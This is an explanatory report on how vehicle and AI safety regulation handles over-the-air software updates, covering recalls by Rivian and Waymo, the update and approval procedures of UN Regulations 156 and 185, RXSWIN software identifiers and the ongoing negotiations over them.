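# Regulatory scope creep when safety rules meet over-the-air software updates

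## Why software updates strain vehicle and AI safety rules

Regulatory scope creep occurs when a rule's duties spread to changes that its drafters did not write it to cover. It has become a practical issue for cars and AI systems because their makers keep changing them after sale. Through remote updates, a carmaker can alter how a vehicle brakes, and a software firm can replace the AI model inside a hiring tool or a medical device. Most safety law developed around products that stayed the same after leaving the factory, so regulators in Europe, Japan, China and the United States have to decide which later changes need approval, which need only a report, and which need neither.

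A minor collision shows how the problem arises. On 14 May 2025, a Rivian R1S, an electric SUV, hit the car ahead in stop-and-go traffic at 6 miles per hour. The driver had switched on Highway Assist, which steers, accelerates and brakes on highways. The system misclassified what was in front of it, and the driver did not brake either. Nobody was hurt. Rivian opened an investigation five days later, and on 3 June it sent the fleet new software that changed how the system classifies objects in such situations.

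On 29 August, after the new software had gone out, Rivian decided to treat the change as a safety matter and conduct a recall, the legal process by which a maker reports a safety defect, tells owners and remedies it free of charge. On 8 September it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), a standard form of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. By then more than 99 per cent of the 24,214 vehicles had the new software. Rivian planned to post its letters to owners on 4 November, five months after the fix.

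The paperwork looks pointless only if one assumes that the June software did what Rivian intended and nothing else, which is a large assumption for driving software.

### What an over-the-air update changes

An over-the-air update is a software change that a maker sends wirelessly to a vehicle or device, without a workshop visit. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Over-the-air (OTA)* (2023) also covers configuration settings, so an update need not contain a new program. Updates are a minor interruption for owners; Rivian told its customers to allow about an hour.

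One such update can change many parts of a car. GM's notes for one update to the 2026 Chevrolet Equinox EV list corrections to the daytime running lamps, the low-tyre-pressure alert and the speed at which pedestrian alerts sound. The same update improved stability control on uneven ground and braking on slippery surfaces. Updates also come often. Tessie, a service that tracks Tesla releases, lists versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software issued on 14 April 2026 (*Version 2026.2.9.7*, 2026), 17 May (*Version 2026.14.6.6*, 2026) and 15 June (*Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, promised the American regulator more updates after a December 2025 recall, "as is the nature of ADS software development" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025).

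An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without human supervision, within stated conditions. A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while the human driver remains responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the driver-assistance rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), distinguishes the two by responsibility, since only an ADS may let the driver disengage from the task. Highway Assist and Tesla's supervised software are driver assistance, however much of the steering they do. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs its robotaxis on an ADS.

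The distinction matters for updates because it determines whether a driver is there to catch a bad one. A robotaxi has no driver, but with driver assistance, the person in the seat is supposed to notice a problem and take over. The Rivian driver did not. The drafters of Regulation 171 expected such lapses, warning that drivers trust a system more and supervise it less as it improves. An update that improves driver assistance can therefore make drivers less likely to catch a fault in the next one.

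### Two legal designs for a finished product

Europe and Japan rely on type approval, in which an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. A 1958 treaty deposited with the United Nations (2026) commits its members to recognise one another's approvals. Under Regulation 171, a typical case, the maker describes the design to the authority and submits one representative vehicle. If it passes, the authority approves the whole type, meaning every vehicle that does not differ from it in essential aspects such as the design of the assistance system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended type approval to the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

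Type approval requires a manufacturer to get an authority's agreement before releasing a new model, and this requirement can also apply to updates. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) describes the process for new steering software that affects compliance. The authority must first extend the existing approval to cover the changed vehicle, and only then may the maker update cars already on the road. Zastrow, a regulation specialist at the carmaker Stellantis, chaired the technical committee of the international carmakers' association.

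The United States has no type approval. Under self-certification, the maker declares that a vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator checks only afterwards, if at all. Zoox certified a robotaxi without traditional driving controls in 2022. NHTSA opened a probe into that certification in March 2023, and the probe was still open two years later (Shepardson, 2025, *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*). Once vehicles are in use, American law relies on after-the-fact duties to report, notify or correct, as in Rivian's recall, and these duties do not hold up release.

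Both designs assumed that a product does not change. One representative vehicle can stand for a hundred thousand others only while the others stay like it. The American recall form reflects this assumption, with boxes for production dates, a component part number and a description of how the new component differs from the old. These boxes suit physical parts such as brake hoses. For software recalls, Rivian entered "Software Versions before 2025.18.30" as its part number, and Waymo entered the dates of two software releases as its production dates.

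Both designs allowed for some change, with extensions for revised models and recalls for faults found late. But the drafters did not foresee a stream of changes to vehicles already sold. Newer rules try to address this by examining the company as well as the car. UN Regulation 156 requires a software update management system, an audited company process for preparing, checking and recording updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such audits as very different from conventional vehicle regulation.

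### Why a small fix may not stay small

Ordinary code can fail too. In Tesla's release 2023.32.4, the program that detects a blocked camera did not run on the camera in the pillar between the doors unless the driver had switched Full Self-Driving on. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* explains that UN Regulation 79, the steering rule, requires a warning when that camera is blocked and forbids the system to change lanes. The fault persisted through release 2024.26.7. But it was a scheduling error, and an engineer can trace that kind of error to the instruction responsible and work out what else depends on it.

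A learned model has no single instruction that engineers can point to for a given behaviour. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the outputs suit the examples. Suppose the model's output in situation *a* is f(a; w), where w stands for all the weights. Retraining on examples of *a* changes the weights by some small amount Δw. The output in any other situation *b* then shifts by roughly the gradient of f(b; w) with respect to w, multiplied by Δw. That product is zero only if the change in weights has no effect in *b*, to first order, and nothing guarantees this when the model uses the same weights in both situations. Engineers can hold the output in *b* steady by keeping old examples in the training data and testing again afterwards, but only for the situations they think to include.

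Tesla's April 2026 notes attribute improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios" to a change in one stage of training. A change with such broad effects can also make performance worse in some scenarios, and the notes do not list which scenarios changed.

Robotaxi companies routinely retrain their driving models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and engineers generate better alternatives for those moments and train the driving model on them. The critic then checks the fix in simulation, and Waymo releases the model once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The loop starts from individual lapses but produces a new version of the whole driving model.

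Waymo's own record contains the clearest example of a change to one function affecting another. Its cars had long had features for moving out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September and reported 12 citations by mid-November, with no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

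This was a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. Waymo did not specify whether the August change involved retraining, rewritten code or both, so the case does not isolate the effect of learning. It does show that a truthful description of an update can leave out its risks. "Better prediction of other road users" would have been a fair summary of the plan for the August release, but it would not have led readers to think of school buses.

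Corrections are also sometimes released with other changes. Waymo sent out the school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November along with other changes to how its cars behave around stopped school buses. Its June 2026 update to keep cars out of freeway construction zones also changed how they respond to emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Engineering trends are making the effects of software updates harder to contain. Early self-driving systems used separate models, one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights, so retraining the traffic-light model did not change the pedestrian model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends fewer, larger models because the old patchwork became unmaintainable. Some developers use one "end-to-end" model for the whole task, from camera image to steering.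 According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN working papers, Japan has asked UN negotiators to consider special requirements for such systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and the causes of a crash are hard to trace. As a safeguard, Waymo uses a separate layer in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo has a commercial interest in contrasting its approach with end-to-end models, since its competitors increasingly rely on them, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes.

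Outside cars, another problem is that one company's update can disturb another company's product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the research centre CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor improves its model by recalibrating it on newer patients. The ward system then receives scores in a range for which it was not validated, and its performance may fall although its own vendor has changed nothing.

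### Three questions to put to every rule

The definition of "creep" is neutral, although the word sounds like a complaint. A duty that extends to changes its drafters never imagined can prevent a death, or it can cover trivial changes and waste time. Telling which has happened requires examining each regime separately to see what its trigger (the condition that brings the duty into force) was written to cover, what it covers now, what duty follows, and whether that duty applies before or after release.

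The Rivian recall hardly stretched the recall rule, which applies to safety defects in vehicles. The defect was a misclassification that had contributed to a crash. The recall duty applied after release and delayed nothing, so any complaint would be about late and redundant letters and would have little to do with scope.

The EU AI Act presents a harder case, because a company that puts a general-purpose AI tool to a high-risk use can take on a provider's duties. CERRE describes an employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which some people in the personnel department use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. This raises the question of whether the employer has become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. CERRE warns that a low threshold for provider status would cover many such users, against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The warning comes from a series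 that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, though CERRE asserts its independence. The worry is still plausible, because an employer that has altered no software would carry duties that lawmakers wrote for developers.

There is a good case that none of this is scope creep. On this view, a safety rule exists to protect people from the car that is on the road today, and a certificate for last year's software is little evidence of that car's safety. Carmakers wanted updates partly to add new functions to cars they had already sold, as Zastrow acknowledged. Regulation 156 was written for updates, with the stated aim that software "is and stays compliant" with type approval, so applying it to them does not widen its scope. Similar reasoning underlies the automated-driving rules that UN negotiators agreed in June 2026, which require makers to run audited safety management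 over a system's full life cycle. According to UN News (2026), UNECE argued that common rules give manufacturers clarity and consumers confidence. Waymo applies a similar standard to itself, committing in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) to put safety-relevant updates through the same analysis as its first driverless launch.

This seems right as an argument for having duties after sale, but it does not settle which duties or when they should apply. If a braking fix needs prior approval, vehicles keep the old fault while the authority deliberates. A duty that applies only after release lets a bad update reach the whole fleet before anyone outside the company has examined it. Much depends on how good the outside review would be. An authority reviewing Waymo's August 2025 release would have had to find a school-bus fault that Waymo's own checks had missed.

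## How UN Regulation 156 sorts software updates

Under UN Regulation 156, most software updates go out without an authority checking them for faults first. The carmaker judges whether an update could affect anything an authority has approved. If it decides the update could not, it may release the software without contacting an authority. Authorities first audit how the company makes these judgements, and later review a sample of them.

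The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. It applies to vehicles that permit software updates, by cable or over the air, including passenger cars, lorries, trailers and towed farm equipment. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it applied in the European Union from July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers update approved characteristics after registration, and from July 2024 to all new types. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new vehicles of older types, but only where the maker carries out such updates. India has adopted most of the UN text in a national standard, AIS 190, and China has its own standard for software updates.

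### Auditing the company

A carmaker needs a company certificate before it can get approval for any vehicle. Under the original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the maker describes its software update management system and signs a declaration that it has the necessary processes. The approval authority, or a test organisation acting for it, then assesses twelve processes. Some concern record-keeping, and the rest are steps each update must go through. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time during that period and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate simply expires, the company keeps its existing vehicle approvals.

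Auditors judge these processes mostly on paper. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), a handbook from an Indian test agency that reproduces UN guidance, lists organisation charts, workflow charts, written procedures and sample results as evidence a company might offer. For several processes, including the one for tracing how a change in one system affects others, ICAT accepts samples made with dummy data. Dummy data is reasonable in an audit that takes place before the first update, but it means the certificate covers only procedures, and a company can follow a good procedure and still miss a fault.

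The UN working group that wrote the guidance accepted that such knock-on effects can be traced only so far. Its method is to list the systems that exchange data with the updated one and assess the impact on each. Waymo's school-bus fault, an American case, suggests that listing these connections is not always enough. An engineer could easily have recorded that the car's predictions about other road users feed into its choice of path, but Waymo's checks missed the effect at one particular kind of stop.

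### What the vehicle must be able to do

Once the maker has its own certificate, it applies for approval of a vehicle type. "Type" is unusually broad here. As Zastrow explained, it covers all of a maker's vehicles that use the same technical solution for updates, so a small hatchback and a large SUV can share one approval. The authority or its test organisation examines a vehicle to check whether the maker has built in the measures it documented, which must include reasonable protection against tampering and invalid updates.

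Over-the-air updates carry extra requirements because there may be no mechanic nearby. If an installation fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning a mode of operation without unreasonable risk. Installation may begin only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. If installation could affect safety, technical means must prevent it until the car is in a suitable condition. If installing while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent the car from being driven during installation and lock any function that could interfere. Updates that require skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

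Users receive information, but the regulation gives them no veto. Before installation the maker must be able to tell them:

- the purpose of the update and any changes to the vehicle's functions
- how long installation should take, and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile
- any instructions that help them to install it safely

Afterwards it must be able to tell them whether the installation worked and what has changed.

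These requirements all concern installation. The recovery rule helps a car whose update fails partway through, but not a car that brakes worse after a correctly installed update. The regulation also does not require staged release, in which a maker sends an update to a small part of the fleet first, although this is an obvious way to limit the harm from such an update.

### One update from target list to release

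A carmaker that wants to change its lane-keeping steering software first identifies the cars that should get the update by their individual vehicle identification numbers. It then checks that the update is compatible with those cars' last known hardware and software. No authority takes part in either step.

The maker then has to assess whether the update will affect an approved system, by checking whether it alters any parameters that define the system or that the authority relied on when approving it. The maker also has to check whether the update adds, changes or switches on a function that was absent or inactive at approval. This includes considering whether entries in the approval documents would need rewriting, whether the old test results would no longer cover the car, and whether the changed function would affect the approval in some other way.

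If an update won't affect compliance, the maker can proceed without contacting the authority, according to ICAT's text, which gives bug fixes as the example. If the update "may or will" affect compliance, the maker must first seek an extension of the existing approval or a new one. Only in this case must an authority act before release. Its agreement may not be enough, because national law governs the registration of the affected cars. In 2021 Zastrow listed harmonising those laws among the regulation's unfinished tasks, so that makers could send approval-relevant updates to cars already on the road.

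On either path, the maker must assess whether the update affects any other system needed for the car's safe and continued operation. It must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation tests. For each update, it records the purpose, the systems the update may affect, which of them are approved, and whether it sought an approval. Then it informs users and releases the software.

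The authority must periodically check the maker's processes and decisions, particularly where the maker chose not to notify it, and may do so by sampling. The regulation does not set a sample size or an interval for these checks. If the authority finds a breach, it can withdraw the approval, a severe penalty that is rare, perhaps because it is so severe.

The process tests whether an update affects compliance with approvals, which is only loosely related to danger. An update that makes steering safer has to wait for an extension if it changes a figure in the approval documents. But a maker can release an update that makes the car worse at something no regulation covers as soon as its own safety assessment has passed it. In doubtful cases, a maker saves time by deciding that approval is unaffected, and the later sample is the main check on that temptation.

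The core of Regulation 156 shows little scope creep, since its drafters left ordinary bug fixes to the manufacturer. But the regulation's reach can grow without amendment. Each time the UN adopts a regulation for another software-driven function, that function becomes an approved characteristic, and updates to it may need an extension of the type approval. Regulation 171 did this for driver assistance, and Regulation 185 has done it for automated driving systems, with further rules on changes.

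### The RXSWIN, by way of the steering

A car's software versions change with almost every release, including releases that only touch the music player, so a roadside inspector cannot tell from a version number whether the steering software is what an authority approved. The RXSWIN is meant to solve this by identifying the software that matters to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. The regulation's number replaces the X, so the identifier for steering, under Regulation 79, is the R79SWIN. The maker chooses the identifier and keeps a register of every software version it covers, with checksums that show whether anyone has altered the code. The car or the maker's records link the identifier to the installed software, and an inspector can read the identifier through the diagnostic socket.

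Zastrow illustrated the system with a car whose steering approval was number 00322, extension 00, and whose R79SWIN was 0023. The first of two hypothetical updates to that car corrects a fault in how the steering computer stores its error log. The steering behaves as before, so the approval documents and test results still hold. The software gets a new version number, but the R79SWIN stays 0023 because it changes only when the approval does. The maker adds the new version and its checksum to the register under 0023 and releases the update.

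The second update raises the maximum speed at which the car will keep itself in lane, which is listed in the approval documents. The maker therefore applies for an extension and submits a new information document with the identifier 0024. The authority reissues the certificate as 00322, extension 01. In Zastrow's account, the maker then notifies the approval authorities that 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road, and those cars receive the update only after that. At the next periodic inspection, the examiner can check that the identifier on the car is authorised.

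| | Error-log fix | Higher lane-keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | New | New |
| R79SWIN | Stays 0023 | Becomes 0024 |
| Steering approval | 00322, extension 00 | 00322, extension 01 |
| Authority's agreement before release | Not needed | Needed |
| Maker's register | New version under 0023 | New entry for 0024 |

Tesla's missing blocked-camera warning is a harder case. Regulation 79 requires the warning, so a correction plainly affects compliance, and on a literal reading of the guidance the maker should seek an extension before releasing it. But the correction would also bring the steering back to what the authority had approved, and presumably neither the documents nor the test results would need to change, which suggests that no extension is needed. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would leave non-compliant cars on the road while an authority processed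 the application, though the text is unclear on this point.

Small fixes do require contact with an authority in one case, when the RXSWIN is not stored on the car. The original regulation then requires the maker to declare the car's software versions to the authority and to update that declaration every time a version changes. This duty does not delay release, but it applies to the error-log fix as well as the steering change. A working paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposed deleting the duty as redundant, since makers would soon be declaring versions under each separate regulation. Japan proposed similar wording in September 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs records that by November Japan's draft had restored the repeated declaration and added a duty to link the software versions to the RXSWIN.

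### The identifier becomes compulsory

In the regulation's original version, makers could choose whether to use the RXSWIN software identifier. In 2021 France proposed tighter requirements for makers that used an alternative, and Germany said at the same meeting that it did not insist on allowing one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An April 2024 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), would have made the identifier mandatory and let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without it by 2028. The following year the international carmakers' association, OICA, offered an alternative to France's draft. Negotiators then revised the French text over a week of talks and adopted it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025).

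The result was a new version of the regulation, which the UN calls the 01 series of amendments. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts such rules, passed it in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs records 42 votes in favour and none against. No country objected in the following six months, and the new version took effect on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

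Under the working group's proposed reading of the 01 series, a maker must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. Companies would have to keep more records, and some may have to change their management systems. An update would still need an extension for the same reasons as before.

A new interpretation document, WP.29/2026/46, went to the World Forum in June 2026 to bring the guidance into line. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes it as non-mandatory guidance on demonstrating compliance through documents, presentations and audits, with reference to ISO 24089:2023, the international standard for vehicle software updates. Such guidance can easily lead to scope creep, because auditors can come to treat an example as a requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that negotiators raised a similar concern in 2020, when they rejected a clarification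 from CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, on the ground that the interpretation document should not indirectly add requirements.

### Software clauses for brakes, speed limiters and tyres

The larger expansion is in other regulations. Regulation 156 describes how to use an RXSWIN with other regulations, but most of those it could apply to had no clause about software. France therefore drafted provisions for brakes, steering, speed limiters, lane-departure warnings, emergency braking and several kinds of driver assistance. The version that went to negotiators in May 2026, GRVA-25-30, covered thirteen regulations, including 155 on cyber security and 156 itself. Makers would have to give the test organisation information on the hardware and software that affect a system's performance, and approval forms would have new fields for the RXSWIN.

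The proposal would also fix a problem with updates to models that have left production. When a maker permanently stops building a type, it tells the authority, which marks the approval as discontinued. A discontinued approval is a poor basis for extensions, although owners may drive the cars for another fifteen years and need corrected software. Under the proposal, production would not count as definitively discontinued while the maker intends to seek extensions for updates to registered cars.

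The other defect arises when rules or hardware change during a model's production run. A car from 2024 and one from 2027 may then need different software under the same regulation. The proposal would let carmakers apply for new approvals that distinguish software versions for cars already on the road from those for new cars, and authorities would avoid repeating tests where possible.

Makers supported parts of this and resisted others. OICA and CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, asked negotiators to drop Regulation 155 from the package. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, they also wanted to remove a requirement that vehicles approved under the lane-keeping and driver-assistance regulations meet the 01 series or later. That requirement bears directly on scope creep, because it would have used two other regulations to impose the newest version of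 a third. The working group agreed to most of the makers' list in early September 2026, but it sent the points on Regulation 155 and the lane-keeping regulation back for new wording. The Netherlands was worried about the discontinuation clause and multiple approvals for one vehicle.

Later that month the package reached the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. The working party put a revised text on the agenda of its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130*, 2026).

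France has also urged the other working parties to amend their regulations. A proposal of June 2026 would add the same provisions to six more, on subjects such as vehicle noise and tyre-pressure monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). When France first raised the idea in the noise working party in February, OICA's representative doubted that the change would add value and warned that Regulation 156 and the noise rules would refer to each other in a circle. France replied that the World Forum had asked for the work to go ahead in good time and that the EU was amending its own legislation in the same way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

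OICA's objection has some force for a tyre rule, where a software change that affects approval is presumably uncommon. It is weaker for steering and braking. In 2021 Zastrow, who chaired OICA's own technical committee, listed adding the RXSWIN to the relevant system regulations as a task still to do. Leaving the software provisions out of a regulation could also restrict makers more than adding them. Japan asked in September 2026 whether makers may perform approval-relevant updates at all under regulations that lack these provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. If the answer is no, omitting the provisions blocks these updates rather than leaving them unrestricted.

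### Approval numbers that stand still

Part of an approval number identifies which version of a regulation a vehicle type met. Under Regulation 156, the first two digits give the series of amendments. The approval mark on the vehicle must be indelible, so an update can bring a car under a later extension while the mark still shows the old approval.

A November 2025 workshop paper argued that countries need to be able to show that a vehicle complies at particular moments in its life, while existing arrangements focus mainly on when it goes on the market. It proposed a new numbering system for extensions that takes updates into account. Britain had already submitted a paper on numbering that September, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*, but the question was still pending in May 2026.

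The working group's draft mandate for the years to November 2029 mentions two possible outcomes: a change to approval numbering or a classification of update categories. The second could matter far more to makers. At present, an update either affects an approval or does not. The draft leaves open whether a finer scale could give minor approval-relevant changes a quicker route or create duties for updates that now need no contact.

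### Trailers, ambulances and add-on parts

Regulation 156 is easiest to apply when one company designs the whole vehicle and controls its software, but many commercial vehicles have several makers. A van manufacturer builds a chassis and cab, and another firm turns it into an ambulance, a motor caravan or a refrigerated truck. The second firm may have added equipment that the van manufacturer doesn't know about, so when the manufacturer checks an update against the "last known" configuration, that configuration may be out of date.

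The EU has given these completed vehicles until July 2029 to comply. The regulation has covered trailers from the start, although trailer builders are often small firms with little software expertise. CLCCR, the association of trailer and body builders, proposed a way to apply the regulation to its members at a UN workshop in November 2025, and OICA presented a paper on multi-stage vehicles the following March. The working group has since discussed amendments for multi-stage approval, including simpler handling for low-risk devices.

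Progress has been faster on Regulation 155, the companion rule on cyber security. In September 2026 the working party adopted a clarification of that rule's scope for multi-stage vehicles, which is due for a vote in March 2027. Britain has also proposed letting suppliers obtain cyber security approval for single components, and has narrowed the proposal to parts that draw power or read data through interfaces the vehicle's approval already covers. Discussions continued in May over whether components should also have RXSWINs. If a component had its own approval, the rules would have to cover what happens when its supplier updates it, and the vehicle maker would have to keep track of both the component's approval and the vehicle's.

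### One authority or two

The sharpest dispute is over whether the automatic recognition given to vehicle approvals should extend to carmakers' management-system certificates. A carmaker can get its certificate from one country's authority and its vehicle approval from another's. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that several delegations argued against the extension in September 2025. Industry representatives replied that carmakers could need it in some situations.

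In March 2026 Germany proposed that the authority granting the vehicle approval must also have issued the company certificate. It reported a case in which two authorities had split the work, which caused problems for both assessment and enforcement. In May, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain joined Germany in sponsoring amendments to Regulations 155 and 156.

The sampling arrangement makes the German concern serious. Most updates never come before an authority, so outside control depends on someone inspecting the maker's decisions afterwards. An authority that approved a vehicle based on another country's audit may know little about how the maker reaches those decisions. Japan has raised a related doubt about whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can expect access to the maker's RXSWIN register.

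The makers answer that the audit assesses a company, which is the same wherever it applies. In their September 2026 paper, OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR argued that a single-authority rule would lead to several approvals of one management system, more paperwork, and uncertainty about what happens if one authority challenges a certificate. Comments that GlobalAutoRegs lists under Britain's name had raised similar worries in April, before Britain became a sponsor. The comments also noted that ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, has no such condition. The burden would fall mainly on makers that use several authorities.

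Both sides have offered compromises. In August, Britain suggested that authorities could still cooperate and accept documents from earlier audits, which would make a second audit much cheaper than the first. In June, OICA and CLEPA had proposed that, under the cyber security rule, an authority could demand information about a certificate issued elsewhere and refuse the vehicle approval if it received too little. Their September paper would let an authority use another's certificate if the two agree and record the agreement in the approval documents.

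The makers' version would largely solve the lack of information. It is less clear that it would solve the enforcement problem, because an authority that finds bad decisions in its sample could withdraw its own vehicle approval but not the company certificate behind it. The working group discussed the question on 3 September and reached no consensus.

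## Approving changes to automated driving systems under UN rules

Under Regulation 156, an update must wait for an authority only if it may affect something the authority has approved. This is easy to judge when the approved item is a maximum lane-keeping speed on a form. It is much harder under UN Regulation 185, the new rule for automated driving systems, because the authority there largely approves the manufacturer's own argument that its system is safe.

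The World Forum adopted Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to robotaxis and to cars that drive themselves on a motorway but need the person inside to take over when asked.

### Not yet in force

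The UN Secretary-General, who administers the 1958 treaty, received the text of the regulation on 28 July 2026 and notified governments two days later. Under the UN notice, they have six months to object, and the regulation becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. It therefore cannot bind anyone before late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at about a month. No manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation yet, so no authority has had to decide what to do about an update to a system approved under it.

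Negotiators wrote a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 treaty that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Covington's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes it as a non-binding template. Its technical content is largely the same as the UN regulation's, but a designated assessor may review the safety evidence instead of an approval authority. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each treaty member should start adopting some or all of the text domestically, and must write to the World Forum with its reasons if it cannot.

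According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate told negotiators in January that the Chinese rule would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions. The United States has so far moved towards voluntary guidance. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updating it, with possible chapters on safety cases and on improving systems after deployment. The same software release could therefore need an authority's agreement in Germany but not in the United States.

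### Fixed tests for lane keeping and driver assistance

Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping. Its original version let a driver stop watching the road in motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour. One of its requirements concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. If that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

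TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and TTC is the time to collision in seconds, calculated as the gap divided by v when the other car enters the lane. The 6 is the braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres, so a system fails if it hits a car that cuts in with a larger gap.

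When a requirement sets a specific manoeuvre and a pass mark, an update is fairly easy to check. The manufacturer and then a test organisation can repeat the manoeuvre with the new software and apply the same pass mark as before. However, a new version can pass every listed test and still drive worse in a situation the tests don't cover.

Regulation 171, on driver assistance, also combines validation with rules on change. UNECE's text has separate chapters on system validation, monitoring, software identification and the modification of an approved type. Under both rules, authorities rely on tests and also examine how the maker designed the system and managed its risks. The difference from Regulation 185 is one of degree, and it is narrowing. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted changes to Regulation 157's safety management provisions and brought Regulation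 171's provisions on continued compliance into line with Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What a safety case contains

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric that has a clear cutoff.

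A safety case has three layers: claims, arguments and evidence. A maker might claim that its robotaxi gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings. The argument would be that its engineers have identified the ways the car could fail to do so and shown that each is rare enough. The evidence would be simulations, track tests and records from public roads. Many such claims support a general one, that the system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human.

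Comparison with a human driver is a looser standard than the cut-in formula. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers explain how they define and apply the comparison, and no method counts as better than the others. Two makers can use different methods. One maker could also change its method between software versions, which would make it harder to tell whether an update had improved anything.

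Besides reviewing the safety case, the authority audits the maker's safety management system, the processes by which the company finds and controls risks over the driving system's life. It also examines whether the maker's simulations are credible, and it can run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in the safety case. The tests could be virtual, and could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions for which the maker designed the system.

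SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed requiring makers to analyse the root cause of every collision during their own road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the automated driving system had contributed, the maker would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause in the final version. The term "final version" suits a vehicle that leaves the factory finished, but if engineers retrain a driving model every month, the next release replaces the approved version.

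Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities because judging a safety argument takes more skill than taking a measurement. When Switzerland asked whether these requirements also apply to authorities in countries that only accept another country's approval, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Other countries must therefore trust that authority's judgment of the safety case, which requires much more trust than accepting its measurements. They must do so again each time it approves a change.

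### Who judges a changed system

The manufacturer makes the first assessment of a change. It identifies which claims in the safety case depend on the changed software, produces new evidence for them and revises the case, following the procedures the authority has audited. Under Regulation 156, it must also assess whether the update may affect the approval.

If it may, the usual type-approval process applies. UN vehicle regulations usually contain the same clause on modifications, which requires the maker to notify the authority that granted the approval. The authority can record a revision if the documents change but an appreciable adverse effect is unlikely. It issues an extension if the change requires further inspections or tests, or alters the approval certificate. A large enough change needs a new approval.

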